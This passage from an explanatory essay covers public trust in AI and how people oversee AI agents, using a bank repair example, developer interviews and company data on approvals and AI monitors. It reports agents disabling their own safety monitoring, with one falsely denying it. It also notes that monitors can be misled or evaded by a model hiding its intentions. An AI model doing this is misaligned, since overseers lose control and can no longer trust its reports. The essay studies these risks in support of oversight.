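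Comparisons between countries fit the theory less well, because people in high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic about their government's use of AI. More than 40% of people in Norway, Estonia, Ireland and the United Kingdom, among others, expressed low confidence in it, while Korea and Switzerland had notably more optimists.

Trust in governments as regulators varies even more. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 54% of people across 30 countries trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) puts the figure at 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed, and 81% in Singapore. Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary guidelines for AI, so its citizens are probably expressing confidence in their government generally.

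Stanford HAI also reports comparatively low trust in AI in Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which are all subject to the EU's AI Act, and the highest trust in India and Nigeria. Knowles and Richards could fairly reply that their theory calls for a regulatory system that visibly works, and that Europeans have seen little enforcement because the Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Surveys before and after that date would test the theory better.

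The clearest sign that people judge the authorities comes from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from August 2024 and February 2026, before and after a Republican president replaced a Democrat.

| Share with little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, in the government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% |
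| Democrats, in the government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans, in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats, in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% |

Some of the change in views of the government may be a response to policy, because the new president revoked his predecessor's order on AI on his first day. Policy explains the answers about companies less well, since Republicans and Democrats were judging the same companies and their confidence moved in opposite directions. Unless they care about very different things, at least one group was not responding to how the companies behaved. Knowles and Richards therefore seem right that people look to those in charge, but party loyalty can affect what people think of an authority as much as its record does.

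Public opinion hasn't closely followed changes in the technology either. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since, while AI systems have become far more capable. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at driving or giving medical advice has fallen since 2023, but the share who think it does more harm than good is about the same, at 39%. These views are compatible, since a more capable system can also do more harm.

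### Should governments try to raise trust?

The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, wants to build public trust so that people adopt AI faster. In its survey, 38% of respondents named a lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using AI, more than named any other barrier. Distrust can be harmful. For example, a woman who avoided breast screening because radiologists used AI would miss a test that, in the Swedish trial, found more cancers with AI than without it.

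A campaign to raise trust may not change much. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 60% say lack of interest is a major reason, 54% cite concern about their personal information, and 45% cite doubts about accuracy. Some of those doubts are justified. The institute describes a spiral in which people who trust AI use it more and people who use it trust it more. If so, familiarity could raise trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one.

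Knowles and Richards object to treating distrust as an obstacle to adoption. Distrust draws attention to how AI fails people, most of whom can't act on their distrust by switching to another provider. A campaign that reduced distrust without improving the safeguards would therefore remove some of the pressure to improve them. It would also encourage misplaced trust, like that of the Australians who believed their Robodebt letters and paid money they didn't owe.

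Their remedy carries a similar risk. They want companies and regulators to publicise audits, certificates and the withdrawal of harmful systems, provided the audits are genuine. But the public may find an audit as hard to assess as a model, and signs of authority can mislead, as Zholia Alemi's white coat misled her patients.

Governments still have good reason to care about public trust. In Lancaster University's *Trust and trustworthiness are essential for AI systems*, Knowles warns that distrust of AI could spread to the agencies, hospitals and schools that use it. Knowles and Richards (2024), in *ACM Techbrief*, add that people will trust a trustworthy system only if it seems trustworthy from their own point of view. A government can properly show people good safeguards and correct false beliefs, such as the one about GPs. It should not set a target for the level of trust, because advertising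 may be the cheapest way to reach it. O'Neill's aim of well-placed trust is better, and it sometimes requires people to trust less.

### How to tell whether trust is well placed

A survey can measure how much people trust AI, but it can't show whether that is the right amount. To find out, researchers need to test whether trust changes when a system's quality changes, as Jacovi and colleagues proposed for individual users.

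Suppose one bank lets auditors correct its credit model and publishes the fall in wrongful refusals. A second leaves its model unchanged but runs a friendly advertising campaign. A third switches to a cheaper, less accurate model, and a newspaper reports the results. Researchers survey applicants at all three banks before and after, including those who were refused. If trust follows trustworthiness, it rises at the first bank, stays the same at the second and falls at the third. If it rises as much at the second bank as at the first, people are responding to publicity rather than to improvements in the model.

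Real events allow similar comparisons. Researchers could check whether Australians' trust in OpenAI fell after the government disclosed the Medicare breach, and whether it fell further than their trust in other AI companies. The data may already exist, because the polling firm Morning Consult continuously tracks opinion of more than 3,000 brands (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). Researchers could also check whether confidence in regulators rises after they find and correct a harmful system, among supporters of the opposition as well as the government.

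People seem to recognise some warning signs. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. That is a sensible response to a conflict of interest, but respondents were only predicting how they would react. Their actual behaviour would be better evidence, for example if users of a chatbot with adverts checked its product recommendations more often than its answers about history.

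## What changes when AI systems act as agents?

Most Britons who trust AI to compare prices would not trust it to place the order, which is one of the many steps an AI agent carries out.

Agents change the overseer's job. A loan officer sees one score per file and can reject that score before it affects the applicant. Someone overseeing an agent has to follow a series of actions, many of which have already taken effect by the time she reads about them. Each step may also look harmless by itself. Looking up a customer's address is routine, and so is sending an email, but an agent that does both may have sent the address to a stranger. The overall task can look harmless too, as it did with the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal while researching medical spending.

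As Gaube and colleagues argue, overseers need both understanding and control. But when an agent acts quickly, an overseer may not understand a problem until it is too late to prevent it.

### One repair in forty steps

Suppose a bank's software sometimes records the same loan payment twice. A developer asks an agent to find the fault, fix it and delete the duplicates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. At that rate, the repair might take 40 actions.

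| What the agent does | Steps | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads files and searches the code | 24 | Nothing to undo |
| Edits files in a working copy | 9 | Yes |
| Runs tests on that copy | 5 | Nothing to undo |
| Downloads a software package | 1 | Not if the package has already done harm |
| Deletes duplicate payments from the live database | 1 | Only if the bank has a backup |

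The developer gets 40 requests if she has to approve every step, but only two if the agent can work freely in its own copy.

She can hardly read everything the agent writes, which is about 2,400 words per prompt and 9,600 for the whole repair. Reading it all would take her roughly 40 minutes. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest ran for more than 45 minutes.

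Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 steps are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. This is only a rough guide, because real agents find and repair some of their own mistakes. Someone who approves steps one at a time has to spot about one bad step in every 100, and the override condition is hardest to meet when errors are that rare.

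Mistakes here have different consequences from those in a loan decision, however. Refusing a good step usually wastes a few minutes, while approving a bad deletion can destroy records. The developer should therefore focus on the last two rows of the table.

Suppose the agent treats two payments as duplicates if the customer, amount and date match. The plumber once paid two instalments of €200 on the same day because he had forgotten one the month before. The agent deletes one, so his file now shows a missed payment. Nobody at the bank chose that rule, and the developer may never learn that the agent used it.

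Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Its own model classified the actions, and the company could not see everything that happened afterwards.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used agents every day. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight:

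- **Control in advance:** Developers write standing instructions and list things the agent must never do, such as deleting certain files.
- **Joint planning:** They draft a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces that they can test separately.
- **Live monitoring:** They watch the agent's actions and stop it if it goes off course.
- **Review afterwards:** They read the code, run tests and ask for corrections.

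Developers rarely monitored agents live, and most read an agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the tasks were small enough that a quick look at the end seemed sufficient. Developers also found intervening frustrating. One said that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so it was easier to stop it and start again.

Reviewing the finished work was the most common topic in the interviews, but it was hard too. Developers understood the agent's code less well than their own, and whenever they asked for a correction they had to check everything again, in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts:

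1. They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
2. They accepted code that passed its tests.
3. They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
4. They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month before.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair, but some are much safer than others. Tests can be excellent checks if they cover what matters, as in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At the bank, a test for remaining duplicates would pass even though the agent had deleted the plumber's genuine payment. The fourth shortcut is the riskiest, because developers rely on it when they are least able to notice a mistake.

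One developer read and approved every line of code because colleagues depended on them to know exactly how it worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would use, which is sensible when little is at stake.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 described their own habits. They were experienced and mostly gave agents small tasks. Less experienced users with longer tasks probably find oversight harder.

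### Approval without review

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

A 97% approval rate is possible even if people read every request, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

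The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than developers at work, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace these requests. The exact figure may not carry over to real work, but the decline over a session fits the fact that people generally struggle to watch for rare events.

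People looked harder at plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code showed them. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, before the work begins, and it covers choices the user already has a view on. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be partly right, but people interrupt for many reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too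 much. The figures don't show how many harmful actions users stopped.

### What could replace constant approval?

Developers of agents have proposed several ways to reduce the number of requests. Each asks the user to trust something different.

| Approach | What the bank's developer does | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for risky steps | Answers two requests | The method that sorts risky steps from safe ones, and her own attention |
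| Limits on what the agent may touch | Gives it a copy of the database | The barrier, and whoever set it up |
| Review of results | Checks the tests and the list of deleted payments | That the results reveal any harm done on the way |
| AI that monitors the agent | Usually nothing | The monitor, and the company that built it |

Requiring approval for risky steps works only if the requests are rare enough to read and clear enough to judge. A developer who asked an agent to delete duplicate payments would probably approve a request to "delete 3,412 duplicate payments" because it matches what she asked for. She would have a better chance of catching a mistake if the request included the rule for finding duplicates and ten examples.

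**Limits on access** don't depend on someone noticing a dangerous action in time. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete the plumber's payment, however badly it reasons. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than letting it grow automatically with the agent's abilities. But tight limits can stop the agent from finishing its task, and then users loosen them. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had given its coding agent, Codex, a standing permission broad enough to cover almost any program.

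**Reviewing results** saves the most time and suits work that people can test thoroughly and throw away if it fails. But it can't undo a deletion, and a correct result may hide harm the agent did along the way. For example, an agent could repair software perfectly after copying customers' records to a public website.

**AI monitors** have spread quickly because they rarely interrupt people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed within preset limits. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a user. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the same division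 in the company's daily work, where routine requests go through and riskier ones stop.

### How good are AI monitors?

In Anthropic's experiment, the AI monitor blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the monitor missed, so adding an inattentive person to the monitor would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

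Anthropic did not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Nobody can fully apply the override condition without that figure, though wrongly blocking a command usually causes only a delay.

Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The evaluator Apollo Research attacked the check with invented cases. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

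OpenAI's monitor caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task, for example by weakening security or permanently deleting something. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the monitor does not guarantee security, since testers sometimes misled it into approving actions. They also say it would not protect against a model that hid its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm within its permitted limits.

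The monitor probably wouldn't protect the plumber's payment either, because it takes into account what the user asked for, and the developer did ask for the duplicates to disappear. An agent and a monitor from the same company may also miss the same problems, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt safer when two different agents gave the same answer, but such agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

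Agents have sometimes weakened or evaded monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, an organisation that relies on a monitor has to keep it out of the agent's reach and check the monitor's records instead of asking the agent what it did.

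The approaches work best together. The bank could let the agent work on a copy, use an AI monitor to watch for dangerous steps, and require a person to check a sample of the deletions before they reach the live database. It should also make a backup first, so that the only irreversible step can be undone. This probably protects the plumber more than another ten approval requests would. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

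### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

If an AI monitor catches more dangerous commands than people do, it seems reasonable to let it decide which ones to allow. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over how far to take that reasoning.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), provided it could do so safely. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees agree.

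The argument for giving AI control relies on an analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive less. Similarly, if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

Mills linked the view to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

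Other executives rejected a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposed letting AI govern but took a mixed view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He saw reasons for limits there too, for example when AI helps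 build more powerful AI with too little human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its model not to undermine human oversight.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction, but one fits less clearly. In a 2024 essay he described, only as a possibility, a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. That resembles governing more than driving a car.

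*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The criticism is partly fair for coding agents, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced much human approval with AI review. But because Anthropic sells these agents too, Amodei's criticism doesn't show that his company keeps people in control any better than its rivals do.

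### Microsoft's code and the insider comparison

Two months earlier, Microsoft had set out some of its position in a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

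The second rule addresses a real weakness of agents, since Trębacz and colleagues observe that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat a limit as an obstacle. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until someone tests models trained on it, the code is evidence only of how Microsoft wants its models to behave.

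In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models with powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. According to The Next Web, he thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit people they mostly trust. A bank doesn't let one employee both request and approve a large payment, even if she has an excellent record.

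The comparison between agents and employees has limits. Unlike an agent, an employee can lose her job or go to prison, and she works at a speed her colleagues can follow. A thousand copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day deserve the same permissions as employees, but they wrote in April that agents did not yet deserve them.

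### Delegating a task or ceding authority

Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing society over to AI, and they run organisations that build AI systems to do more of people's work. These positions are consistent if delegating a task is different from giving up authority.

A person delegates a task when she sets its aim, can find out what the agent did, can stop it or take the work back, and remains answerable for the result. She cedes authority when the AI system decides the aim, or when nobody can reverse its decisions in practice. A city that allows self-driving cars has delegated the driving, but it still sets the speed limits and can ban the cars after a bad accident. If an AI system set the limits and the city could no longer overrule it, the city would have ceded authority, even if fewer people died on the roads.

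The argument from self-driving cars therefore supports delegation much better than it supports a handover. Better results are a strong reason to let AI drive, but they are not enough to make coercive decisions legitimate, as Danaher argued about algorithms in government.

People can also cede authority without deciding to. The bank's developer chose the task but left the method to the agent, including the rule for finding duplicates. That rule determined which customers appeared to have missed a payment, which is a question of bank policy. If agents make thousands of such choices and nobody reads them, the agents set policy while people believe they are delegating only technical work. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

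The bank could reduce this danger by telling its agents to list every rule they invent that affects customers, and having someone with authority over lending policy approve the list. The list would have far fewer items than the agent's 40 steps. A manager who read the rule "same customer, same amount, same date" might well remember that people sometimes pay two instalments at once.
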